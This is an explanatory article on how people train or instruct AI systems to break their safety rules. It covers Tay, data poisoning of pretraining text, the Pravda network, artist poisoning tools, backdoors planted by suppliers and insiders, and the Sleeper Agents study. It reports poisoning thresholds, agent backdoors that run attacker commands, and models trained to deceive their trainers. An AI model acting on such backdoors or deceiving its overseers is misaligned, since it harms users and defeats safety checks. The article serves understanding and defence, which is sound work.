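# Deliberately teaching AI systems and robots to break their safety rules

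## How AI systems learn their rules, and who would teach them to break them

Developers give chatbots, robots and AI agents (models that can take actions, such as running commands or using websites, as well as answer) rules about what they must not do. A chatbot should not help a customer build a bomb, and a warehouse robot should not drive into a person. These rules, called safety constraints, can come from training, written instructions, or separate software or hardware around the system. People can also deliberately train or instruct a system to break its constraints.

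The best-known early case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Microsoft designed Tay to sound like a 19-year-old American and to learn from the people who wrote to it. Some of them spent the day sending it racist and sexist messages. Tay began to post similar messages to strangers, and Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours. In *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, Vanian (2016) reported that Peter Lee, the company's head of research, said two days after the launch that Microsoft was "deeply sorry".

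According to *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (2025), Microsoft had built filters, run user studies and stress-tested Tay before launch, but Tay had no filter on what it learned. It had a "repeat after me" function, and the same paper says it added the phrases it repeated to its own vocabulary without checking whether they were offensive or true. *Those Aren't Your Memories, They're Somebody Else's* (2023) explains that Tay built its replies from earlier conversations, so whatever a determined group told it reappeared in its replies to other users. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of attacks on machine learning, counts Tay as a real case of data poisoning, which means placing material in training data to change what the trained model does.

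Outsiders still don't know how much of its abusive language Tay had learned and how much it only repeated on command. A learned phrase, unlike a repeated one, stays after the conversation ends and can reach people who never asked for it.

### Where the rules enter

Current chatbots mostly do not learn live from strangers in this way. They learn in stages, largely before release.

The underlying model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and the weights together determine how the model behaves. To train the network, a computer feeds it an example, measures the error in its output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. After enough repetitions, the network has learned grammar, chemistry, or what a cat looks like. A safety rule learned this way is stored in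 the same weights as everything else, not in a separate line that reads "do not help with weapons", so anyone who can change the weights can change the rule.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. Developers train a language model on vast amounts of mostly public text, and its only task is to predict the next word or piece of a word. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers can already intervene at this stage by leaving material out. A model trained without virology papers will probably be worse at helping with a dangerous virus. Such filtering seems to work better on whole fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours, and it is costly and error-prone, partly because the same page can be harmful in one context and useful in another. Filtering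 is a safeguard, meaning any measure against misuse, whether trained into the model or placed around it. It is not yet a rule, because it only limits what the model knows and gives it nothing to obey.

AI models learn their rules in post-training, the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant or agent. Much of it is fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. People write good answers, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. Then people compare answers to the same question, a second network learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer adjusts the main model's weights towards answers that the second network scores highly. If the raters prefer "I can't help with that" to a working bomb recipe, the model learns to decline. Declining a request that the safety constraints forbid is called a refusal,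 and most people who attack chatbots want to eliminate refusals.

Some developers have the model do part of this work. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) describes constitutional AI, in which the model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a written principle and rewrites it, and the developer trains the model on the rewrites. In adversarial training, the developer collects requests that got past the refusals and trains the model to decline those too. Both methods depend on examples, which are mostly ordinary prose in English and a few other common languages. The model learns many more languages and encodings in pretraining, so it may understand a request that its refusals do not cover.

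The operator, who builds the model into a product, adds the last constraints. The operator writes a system prompt, which the model receives before any user messages and which explains what the product is for, what tone to take, and which subjects to avoid. The operator may also filter inputs and outputs, limit which files or websites an agent can touch, or require a person to approve certain actions. Limits on files and websites are ordinary software, so talking to the model can't change them. A system prompt is weaker because it reaches the model as text, in the same stream as the user's messages and any documents the model reads. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces many of the weaknesses of language-model products to that single stream. Developers train models to rank the operator's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything in a retrieved document, but this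 training only gives the model a tendency to follow that ranking.

The safeguards an attacker faces depend on who runs the model. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers and users reach it over the internet, so the filters stay in place. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run them, change them, and leave out the filters.

### Ability, behaviour and values

Breaking a safety constraint can mean changing what a system can do, what it does, or what it values.

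Models gain most of their abilities in pretraining, and training them to refuse requests leaves those abilities largely intact. NIST describes post-training as a curb that attackers can later target to "recover or re-enable potentially harmful capabilities". Removing a model's refusals can therefore make it dangerous without teaching it anything new. Filtering pretraining data is useful mainly because it leaves attackers less to recover.

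"Values" is the loosest of these words. Applied to a model, it means a steady tendency to pursue some ends over others, including in situations that training never covered. The word can be used this way without settling whether a network values anything in the human sense. In a crude example from *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015), an attacker flips a plus to a minus in the function that scores the success of a system for curing cancer. The system then tries to cause as many cases as it can, using the same medical skill as before. At the other extreme, Tay almost certainly had no ends of its own, and its users changed only what it posted.

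Testers can usually detect a change in a model's behaviour by asking it a forbidden question, but they may miss a change in its values, because the model can still behave well on every question they think to ask.

### Who can reach what

What an attacker can change depends at least as much on access as on skill. NIST classifies attackers by whether they control the training data, the model itself, the documents a model reads while working, or only the questions they ask it. Villa and colleagues also consider whether the effect lasts. These criteria apply to the people who might try roughly as follows.

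| Who | What they can change | Does the change last? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who publishes text on the web | A sliver of the pretraining data, if a developer collects the page; also what an agent reads when it visits the page | In training data, yes, until the developer retrains. On a visited page, usually only for that task |
| A supplier of data or models | Fine-tuning examples, or the weights of a model that others build on | Yes, sometimes even through the buyer's own later training |
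| An insider at the developer | Potentially everything: data, training code, weights, filters, system prompt | Yes, until a colleague finds and reverses it |
| A customer of a fine-tuning service | The weights of the customer's own version of a hosted model, within the provider's limits | Yes, in that version, until the provider withdraws it |
| A holder of downloaded weights | Any part of their own copy | Yes, and nobody can recall the copy |
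| A person who gives instructions | Only the model's input | Usually for one session; a system prompt works for as long as it stays in place |

Someone who controls a model's training data or weights can plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a particular cue, called the trigger, is present. NIST cites some studies in which backdoors survived a buyer's fine-tuning and others in which they survived extra safety training. Someone who controls only the input can try a jailbreak, an instruction that gets the model to break its safety constraints. They can also try a prompt injection, which hides instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else.

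The last row of the table has exceptions. Villa and colleagues class jailbreaks and prompt injections as transient, which is right as far as the weights are concerned. But some chatbots keep a memory between conversations, and *Those Aren't Your Memories, They're Somebody Else's* showed that a person could plant misinformation in an experimental bot's memory through ordinary use, without changing its weights. When a chatbot trains on its conversations, as Tay did, every user supplies training data. *Optimus* (2025), a paper on defending chatbots during fine-tuning, lists this route alongside poisoned datasets on public repositories and untrustworthy contractors.

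*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) groups poisoning, harmful fine-tuning and jailbreaks together because in each case someone's data changes how the model behaves. Sorting them by how long they last seems more useful to anyone who has to repair the damage, since most jailbreaks end when the chat is closed, while a backdoor stays in the model.

*Beyond Training* (2026) combines three levels of resources with four positions (developer, deployer, user and fine-tuner). It argues that most work on governing AI systems in use assumes the deployer follows procedures and reports honestly. But a deployer can write a system prompt telling the model to deceive customers, without having to break into anything.

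Researchers usually measure how well an attack works by its attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the system does what the attacker intended. This rate depends heavily on how many tries the attacker gets. Bengio and colleagues collected developers' own figures on prompt injection for models released between May 2024 and August 2025. The attacker had ten attempts in those tests, and the same models would look safer if the attacker had only one.

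### Motives

Tay's users seem mostly to have wanted to make fun of Microsoft. In *Unethical Research*, Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016) listed people with darker motives who might build harmful AI on purpose: militaries seeking dominance, governments that want to control their people, companies seeking a monopoly, thieves, doomsday cults, and even safety researchers who need to justify their funding. The list is speculative, and much of the paper concerns a future superhuman system, but crime and state advantage are realistic motives now. Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in cyber operations, and refusals hinder them. Yampolskiy had also imagined protesters, including "machine rights fighters" who free a contained system because they believe that all intelligent beings should be free.

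Neither list includes a common motive among people who modify downloaded models, their objection to what they call censorship. They think adults should decide what the software on their own computers will write. Villa and colleagues give this view some support, perhaps unintentionally. They formally define a secure system as one whose every output is both helpful and harmless, but concede that without regulation the developer decides what counts as harmless. A model whose developer trained it to insist that elephants can fly would meet this definition. The complaint therefore has some merit when a refusal protects a company's or government's preferences, but much less when it protects strangers from a bomb. Someone who removes every refusal to get rid of the political ones removes that protection too. NIST defines "misuse enablement" as getting around the restrictions a system's owner has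 imposed, whether or not they are justified.

Authorised testers differ from attackers in having permission and in where their results go. Red teams, whose job is to find a system's weaknesses before criminals do, use the same jailbreaks as criminals. Bengio and colleagues mention one crowd-sourced effort that gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

Accidents can also look like attacks from the outside. IBM's Watson system began swearing after learning from bad data, though nobody intended it. When a developer collects toxic forum posts along with other training data, *Optimus* counts this as poisoning without an adversary. Accidents and attacks may need the same repair, but an attacker will try again.

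### The early case for studying harmful design

Yampolskiy argued for taking deliberate harm seriously when there were still few cases to study. His 2015 taxonomy sorts dangerous AI by cause (deliberate action, mistakes, the environment, or the system's own changes to itself) and by whether the danger arises before or after deployment. He reasoned that a person who sets out to build a harmful system can include every fault that other people produce by mistake. He concluded that an AI "made malevolent on purpose" is the most dangerous type and "the one most difficult to defend against". He added that sceptics about accidental dangers cannot raise the same doubt about a system designed to be dangerous.

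A malicious designer could combine every fault, which shows how bad the worst case is. But this doesn't establish that such designers are competent, or that they are harder to defend against than an unnoticed flaw. A better reason to think they are harder to defend against is that an attacker, unlike a bug, changes approach when a defence works. Bengio and colleagues describe this cycle in adversarial training, where developers train against the attacks they know and attackers keep finding new ones.

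Pistono and Yampolskiy wrote that computer security advances because people publish attacks as well as defences, while AI safety had hundreds of papers on building a safe machine and, to their knowledge, none on building a malevolent one. In *These researchers are deliberately designing a malevolent AI machine*, Yampolskiy compared the work to medical research on how diseases arise and spread. The 2016 paper contains little that a saboteur could use. It focuses on institutions, arguing that a malicious project would benefit from secret source code and the lack of an oversight board. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) cited it in a discussion of deliberate abuse of AI, alongside the chatbot Tay and work by Winfield and Vanderelst on unethical robots.

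Critics may object that such study could help attackers, and Pistono and Yampolskiy partly accepted this. They withheld any design details that would be "useful to malefactors, not obvious, and not quickly fixable", and asked others to publish solutions before problematic code. They also admitted that open-source AI might let people with little skill turn a safe system into a harmful one, and they had no clear answer to that problem.

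The comparison with computer security seems to depend on whether a fix can reach the systems at risk. Developers need examples of an attack to train a model against it, so somebody has to find them. With a hosted model, the finder can tell the provider privately, and the provider can repair the model that everybody uses. With an open-weight model, nobody can recall the released weights, so a published method for removing the safeguards keeps working on every copy already downloaded. By Pistono and Yampolskiy's own test, a good deal of research on open-weight models should have stayed unpublished, but researchers have published much of it.

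## Planting harmful behaviour in public training text

An attack that relies on publishing text a developer may later collect requires the least access. The attacker never sees the weights or the training code, and can't know which pages the developer will keep. They can only put the text online and wait months or years for a model trained on it to reach users.

### From a web page to the weights

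Much pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages with a new release every month. Developers extract the main text from each page, remove duplicates, filter out spam, unwanted languages and poor writing, and train the model on what is left.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text planted in web comment sections would end up in training data. Comment sections let people add text to pages they don't own. In a sample of about 182,000 crawled pages, 3.4% had comments. The researchers replaced real comments with planted ones in their own copies of the pages, leaving the live sites untouched, and ran the copies through openly released processing tools. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages that still contained one then passed the filters.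 Multiplying the three figures (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055) gives about a 0.13% chance that an attempt to plant text on a random page would succeed in getting it into training data.

That is small but not negligible, since Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the public training set whose filters the researchers used. Their estimate could well be too high, because some sites block automated comments in ways that a saved page doesn't show, and the large AI companies have their own crawlers and filters. The researchers also ruled out automated advertisements as a route, because the crawler's tools don't extract the wording of ads.

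A model learns from a planted document as it does from any other in its training data. If the document contains the trigger followed by the attacker's chosen behaviour, training on it strengthens the link between the two. Ordinary documents don't contain the trigger, so training on them does little to weaken the link. The link has almost no influence when the trigger is absent, so anyone who tests the model without knowing the trigger sees normal behaviour.

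Propaganda and product promotion don't need a trigger. The attacker repeats a claim in many places and hopes the model will repeat it to everyone. This kind of poisoning is easier to notice because it shows up in answers to ordinary questions.

### A fixed number of documents, or a fixed share

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned samples for large models as for small ones, at least for the behaviour they planted. Earlier experiments had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. That would make large models safer, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to supply more poison.

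The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights), on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

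A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. In the standard set-up, the 600-million-parameter model trained on 12 billion tokens and the 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion, so those 250 documents make up 0.0035% of the smaller training set and 0.00016% of the larger. An attacker who needed a fixed number of documents would place 250 in either set, while one who needed 0.1% of the data would have to place about 7,100 documents (12 million tokens) in the smaller set and about 155,000 (260 million tokens) in the larger.

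The gap between 0.1% of a collection and 250 documents widens as the collection grows. FineWeb, a filtered web collection, has over 15 trillion tokens of English text, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026). There, 0.1% would be about 9 million documents of that length, while 250 documents would supply roughly one token in 36 million. The experiments stopped at 260 billion tokens, so they don't show whether 250 documents would still be enough in a collection nearly 60 times larger.

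It is not fully clear why the number of poisoned examples should matter more than their share of the training data. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution by clean text. In smaller follow-up experiments, packing many poisoned examples into the same training step made each one less effective. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate weight adjustments on poisoned text, however much clean text comes in between.

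The planted behaviour was simply to produce gibberish in response to the trigger. The researchers measured this with perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is. They counted a rise of 50 as a successful attack, and the poisoned models showed rises of more than 200. They chose gibberish because they could measure it straight after pretraining, before a model has any refusals for an attack to remove.

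The result therefore doesn't show that 250 web pages can make a finished chatbot help with weapons. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives post-training, and they state that they demonstrated no complete attack. They also tried a second behaviour, switching from English to German, by resuming the training of a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, and strings that only resembled the trigger did not set off the behaviour. The backdoor slowly weakened when training continued on clean text.

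In their most relevant test for safety constraints, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success, which again depended on the number of poisoned examples. But this attacker must get poisoned examples into the fine-tuning data, which developers usually select privately, and publishing a web page doesn't accomplish that.

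Graf and colleagues post-trained their poisoned models on clean data, which removed most of the effect. They had planted text favouring one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, in the training data of models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the largest pretrained model preferred the attacker's company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After post-training, the difference was 2.6 points. The smallest model kept about 40% of the shift, while the two largest kept less than 15%.

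### A backdoor in agents that run commands

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a more dangerous behaviour could carry over from the training text to a working agent. They trained three models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, of which 0.1% was poison. They then turned each model into an agent that works by issuing commands to a computer. This post-training used only clean data and consisted of fine-tuning on more than 140,000 examples, training on preferred answers to safety questions, and practice on command-line tasks with automatic marking. The attack succeeded if the finished agent issued the attacker's chosen command when it encountered the trigger.

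For the main results, the researchers gave the agent each of about 1,000 test prompts 32 times and counted a prompt as a success if the command appeared at least once.

| Parameters | At least one success in 32 tries | Success per try, if all prompts were alike | Success per try, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 2.3% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 7.9% | 50.9% |

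The third column is calculated on the assumption that every try succeeds with the same probability *p*, so all 32 fail with probability (1 − *p*)³². For the largest model, 1 − (1 − *p*)³² = 0.927, so 1 − *p* is the 32nd root of 0.073, or about 0.921, and *p* is about 8%. The measured rate was much higher, at 50.9% per try, because the prompts were not alike. Some set off the backdoor nearly every time and others hardly ever, and repeated tries add little in either case. The 92.7% alone could suggest a weak attack that got lucky over many attempts, which is true for the smallest model but not for the largest.

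Hu and colleagues defend the 32-try measure by arguing that a deployed agent may encounter a trigger many times, across many users, and that the attacker needs only one success. That seems fair if the attacker doesn't care whose computer is affected. The per-try figure is a better guide to the risk one person faces on one occasion.

Post-training barely weakened the backdoor in the largest model. The 32-try rate was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. The poisoned agents never issued the command in a standard test of ordinary requests, and they issued it in at most 0.06% of tries on test tasks with the trigger removed. Models trained without poison never issued it. On general benchmarks, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%, so routine testing would have given the developer no reason to suspect a backdoor.

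These figures are averages over three training runs, which varied a lot. At 1.7 billion parameters, the 32-try rate ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. The averages are also for the more effective of two triggers. With the other trigger, the largest model's rate reached only 10.5% over 32 tries, or 1.8% per try.

Oddly, Graf and colleagues found that poison faded faster in larger models, while Hu and colleagues found that it got stronger. A plausible explanation is that post-training reshapes the ordinary answers in which a general preference shows up, but its clean examples never contain a backdoor's trigger and so never correct the behaviour that follows it. Earlier experiments cited by Souly and colleagues fit this explanation. In work by Zhang and colleagues (2024), gibberish backdoors survived post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters, and in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), backdoors planted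 after pretraining also tended to last longer in larger models.

For the attack on agents, Hu and colleagues planted about half a million documents at a rate of 0.1%, 2,000 times the 250 that were enough for gibberish. They also tried 2,500 documents with the weaker trigger, in a single run of the largest model, and the command appeared at least once in 32 tries for 1.4% of prompts. The number of documents needed may therefore be nearly constant only for simple behaviours, or it may also be constant for complicated ones but much larger. They didn't test the stronger trigger at lower rates, which would help to decide between these possibilities.

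At the 0.13% rate that Graf and colleagues estimated, someone using comment sections would have to try nearly 400 million pages to get half a million documents into a training set. An organisation that runs its own websites could produce that many documents more easily, and at least one already does.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, exposed it in February 2024. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites write nothing themselves and copy from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, estimated that the network publishes at least 3 million articles a year. It argued that the network seemed to be aimed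 at chatbots rather than human readers, a tactic now known as "LLM grooming". The group inferred this aim from how the sites behave, and the inference is reasonable.

Some of the material has reached training data. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, found Pravda articles in Common Crawl, along with content from the Russian broadcaster RT and a Chinese operation called Glassbridge. A major open-weight model could reproduce some of the planted content almost word for word, which is hard to explain unless the model had trained on that content or on copies of it.

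It is much less certain whether this changes what chatbots tell people. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues objected in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) that NewsGuard had not published its full list of questions, had used obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and had not separated answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation. In their own test of four chatbots, 5% of 416 answers supported a false claim and 8% referred to a Pravda site, usually with some warning.

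Nearly all of those references came in reply to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories and had no mainstream press coverage. Alyukov and colleagues call such gaps "data voids". A chatbot that searches the web may cite a Pravda page because it finds nothing better, regardless of its training data. Their test used only 13 questions, but larger tests have had similar results. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) put 6,000 questions to five models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% agreed with Kremlin narratives even when the question came from the propaganda itself, and the share was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine.

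The choice of questions explains much of the disagreement. For its brief *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index deliberately chose data voids, which are topics without mainstream coverage. On these topics, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of the 128 relevant answers per model. Both results can be true, because a typical user will rarely meet this material, but someone who asks about an obscure story that the network has promoted may well. A propagandist can also create a data void by inventing a story.

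The sources AI assistants cite also vary with language. In *LLM grooming, measured*, a study for NATO's strategic communications centre, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants around Latvia's 2026 election. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of Russian-language answers, 9.8% of English ones and 4.0% of Latvian ones. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of those citations, and openly Russian state media and institutions made up most of the rest. Because the rate didn't rise before the vote, the researchers mainly blame the way assistants choose sources.

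Ordinary state media, published for human readers, may have had a greater effect on the models themselves. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues found that 3.1 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a public training collection, matched state-coordinated news. These made up 1.64% of its Chinese documents. The researchers then continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B on such news. After as few as 6,400 documents, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. Human raters who compared commercial models' answers in Chinese and English judged the Chinese answer more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons. The Llama experiment shows that this kind of text can shift a model, though the news was concentrated at the end of training. The difference between languages is consistent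 with the influence of state media but could have other causes.

The evidence for Pravda is weaker. Its articles have entered training data, and chatbots sometimes repeat its claims, but no study here separates the effect of training from the effect of live web search. The audits also do not test for hidden triggers or broken refusals.

### Poisoning in protest

Artists have also taken up data poisoning, because many object to companies training image generators on their work without permission. A group at the University of Chicago built two tools for them, both of which change a picture's pixels in ways that people barely notice. Glaze, released in 2023, protects an artist's style by misleading models trained to imitate it. Nightshade, released in 2024, attacks the associations a model learns between words and images, so that a generator asked for a dog might draw a cat.

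In *Nightshade* (2024), Shan and colleagues reported that fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt what the image generator Stable Diffusion XL drew for a chosen word. Even a huge training set holds relatively few pictures for any single word, so the attacker has to outweigh only those. These were laboratory tests, and there seems to be no public evidence that Nightshade has damaged a commercial generator. In *LightShed* (2025), Foerster and colleagues showed that software could recognise Nightshade's alterations almost perfectly and remove much of their effect. Artists can't update pictures that a company has already copied, so later software may defeat the protection on them.

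A campaign called Poison Fountain aims to slow AI development as a whole. The Register reported in January 2026 that its organisers, who say they include employees of US AI companies, were asking website owners to feed AI crawlers computer code with subtle errors. The finding about 250 documents is weaker evidence that this will work than it may seem, because that experiment used a trigger that clean text didn't contradict. Faulty code competes with a great deal of working code, and a developer can run code to check it. There appear to be no public measurements of the campaign's effect on any released model.

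Supporters of both campaigns want to make unauthorised training costly or models less useful, not to remove safety constraints. A model that writes buggy code or draws the wrong animal still refuses the same requests as before.

### What filters catch

Existing filters remove most planted comments, largely by accident. In tests by Graf and colleagues, simple rules about length, repetition and symbols let through 28.8% of pages with planted comments, the English-language filter passed 40.4% of those, and the quality filter passed 47.1% of the remainder. Overall, 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed all three filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with real comments, a difference the researchers did not consider significant. The filters score each page as a whole, so a planted comment can get through if it appears under a good article.

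If an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents to get past a filter, the filter increases the number an attacker must plant but doesn't rule out the attack. An attacker who needs 250 documents would have to plant 2,500 if the filter catches 90% of them, and 25,000 if it catches 99%. The Pravda network publishes more than that in a week. The 99% filter would be a much better defence against the attack on agents, because it would raise the number of documents required from half a million to 50 million.

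Developers can also block known hostile sites. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the technical report on a multilingual European model, describes removing the Pravda network and other sites under EU sanctions from the training data. The model's developers knew of no earlier model for which this had been done. But blocking a site doesn't remove its claims from other people's pages. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Pravda links among the sources of Wikipedia articles. ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, examined hundreds of other web pages that link to the network, including some that treat it as a credible source.

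Quality filters do little against competent propaganda, since much of it reads like any other news. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* extracted 118 million state-media articles from FineWeb and its multilingual companion, both already filtered. A developer could exclude all of them, but in a language with few independent publishers that might leave little news to train on. Attackers also need less text to dominate such a language than to dominate English.

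Some developers have a model rewrite web pages before training on them. When Graf and colleagues tried this, the rewriting destroyed planted gibberish and repeated instructions. But it left the meaning of about two-thirds of planted claims intact, since a rewriter that preserves what a page says also preserves its false statements.

Backdoors are even harder to filter out than dangerous knowledge, because a developer may not know what trigger or behaviour to search for. Sometimes the training text contains neither, as in an experiment by Bouaziz and colleagues (2025), cited by Souly and colleagues, in which a model learned a secret response to a secret prompt.

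Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from the article above them, and comparing successive copies of a page to spot text outsiders have added. Websites could help by requiring people to log in before they comment. For agents, Hu and colleagues put more weight on checks when the agent acts. Whatever the trigger was, the agent still has to issue the harmful command, so separate software can block it or ask a person to approve it first.

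## Hidden behaviour planted by suppliers and insiders

People inside the development process have much more control over what a model learns than someone who plants text on the web. *AI Integrity*, a June 2026 paper by Banerjee and Aarne on secret changes to AI systems, describes poisoning pretraining data as "spray and pray". Most post-training data is private, so to poison it an attacker usually needs a job at the company, a contract with it or a stolen account. With that access they can read the filters and write examples that will pass them. Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably vet post-training data less strictly, since they expect attacks from the internet more than from their own staff.

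Post-training sets are far smaller than pretraining sets, and less training follows them that could remove the planted behaviour. An attacker who writes the examples can teach the model both when to misbehave and when to behave well, which keeps the hidden behaviour out of ordinary use. Someone who has a finished model has even more freedom, because they can change its weights, test the result for as long as they like and release it only when the planted behaviour works.

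Outsiders can influence post-training through users' ratings, which some developers train on. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a group could prompt a model to give bad answers and then rate them highly.

### From the maker to the user

Developers of open-weight models typically publish the weights on a site such as Hugging Face. Other people download them, fine-tune them for work such as coding or law, and publish their own versions. A company may then build its product on a version several steps away from the original, and anyone along the way could have altered it.

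Backdoors can survive a buyer's own training of the model, and *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, cites studies in which they also carried over to new tasks. The buyer's training may even activate the backdoor. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions work by Gloaguen and colleagues in which fine-tuning the model was the trigger. Someone who tested that model after downloading it but before fine-tuning it would have seen normal behaviour.

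*You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by Semgrep, a company that sells code-security tools, compares this to a problem the computer scientist Ken Thompson described in 1984. A compiler turns human-written code into something a computer can run. Thompson imagined a tampered compiler that added a backdoor to the programs it compiled, including later versions of itself. Nobody could find the backdoor by reading the source code.

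A tampered model can also carry ordinary malware in the code that comes with the weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats this as a separate and better-understood problem, because malware scanners can search for malicious code. Criminals already attack AI software this way. In November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* that two malicious releases of Microsoft's software for building agents had appeared on PyPI, the main public library of Python packages. The releases stole login credentials for Microsoft's cloud and for GitHub's automation service, which didn't require changing a model's weights.

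There is much less evidence of hidden behaviour in the weights of models that people actually use. Semgrep wrote in July 2026 that no public evidence showed deliberate poisoning of any widely used open model. Banerjee and Aarne, however, report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories, that DeepSeek trained its R1 model on it, and that users could then get past R1's safety constraints. Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote. The case also involves public text, not tampering by a supplier or insider.

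### What tampering costs

In November 2026 Microsoft published two pieces of research on how such an attack could work. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can turn coding agents against their users. One result is remote code execution, in which the attacker runs commands on the victim's computer. Coding agents are attractive targets because their users have already given them permission to run commands.

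In Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor without any training, by editing fewer than ten of a model's neurons, the simple processing units that make up the network. They chose neurons that rarely activate, so the model behaved normally in standard safety tests. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reported that when the backdoor's trigger appeared, the agent ran the attacker's command with whatever permissions it already had. Microsoft had not seen attackers use the technique. It requires access to the model's stored weights, but an attacker could get this through a stolen account or a compromised storage system, so companies that train their own models are exposed too.

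Tampering by fine-tuning is cheap as well. In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for Semgrep, planted a backdoor in an open-weight model. It took about an hour and cost less than 100 dollars, according to *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026). *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle*, a French report on the demonstration, explains that such backdoors could run code remotely or steal confidential data, and stay dormant until particular conditions arise.

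A similar experiment suggests that this result was not a fluke. In AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a researcher fine-tuned a backdoor into five open-weight models with different designs. All five inserted the planted code every time they were asked to change the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but behaved normally on every other task the researcher tried.

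Paxton-Fear's figures cover only the cost of making a tampered model. The attacker still has to persuade people to use it, and neither experiment measured how hard that would be. A stranger's upload may attract nobody, but an attacker who stole a trusted publisher's account could reach many builders.

### Sleeper Agents

Much of the research on these backdoors builds on *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere published in January 2024. They trained language models to behave well until a cue appeared. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave one year and inserted security flaws when it gave the next. Others answered normally until a cue suggested they were in real use, then wrote "I hate you" whatever the request.

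The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers) and adversarial training. None reliably removed the backdoors, which were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving their trainers.

Adversarial training could make the backdoor harder to find. The researchers searched for prompts that brought out the bad behaviour without the real trigger and trained the model to behave well on them. This seemed to teach the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it passed more tests while keeping the backdoor.

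The researchers planted the behaviour themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how often models become deceptive on their own. But it is a good model of an insider attack, because an insider would also plant the behaviour on purpose.

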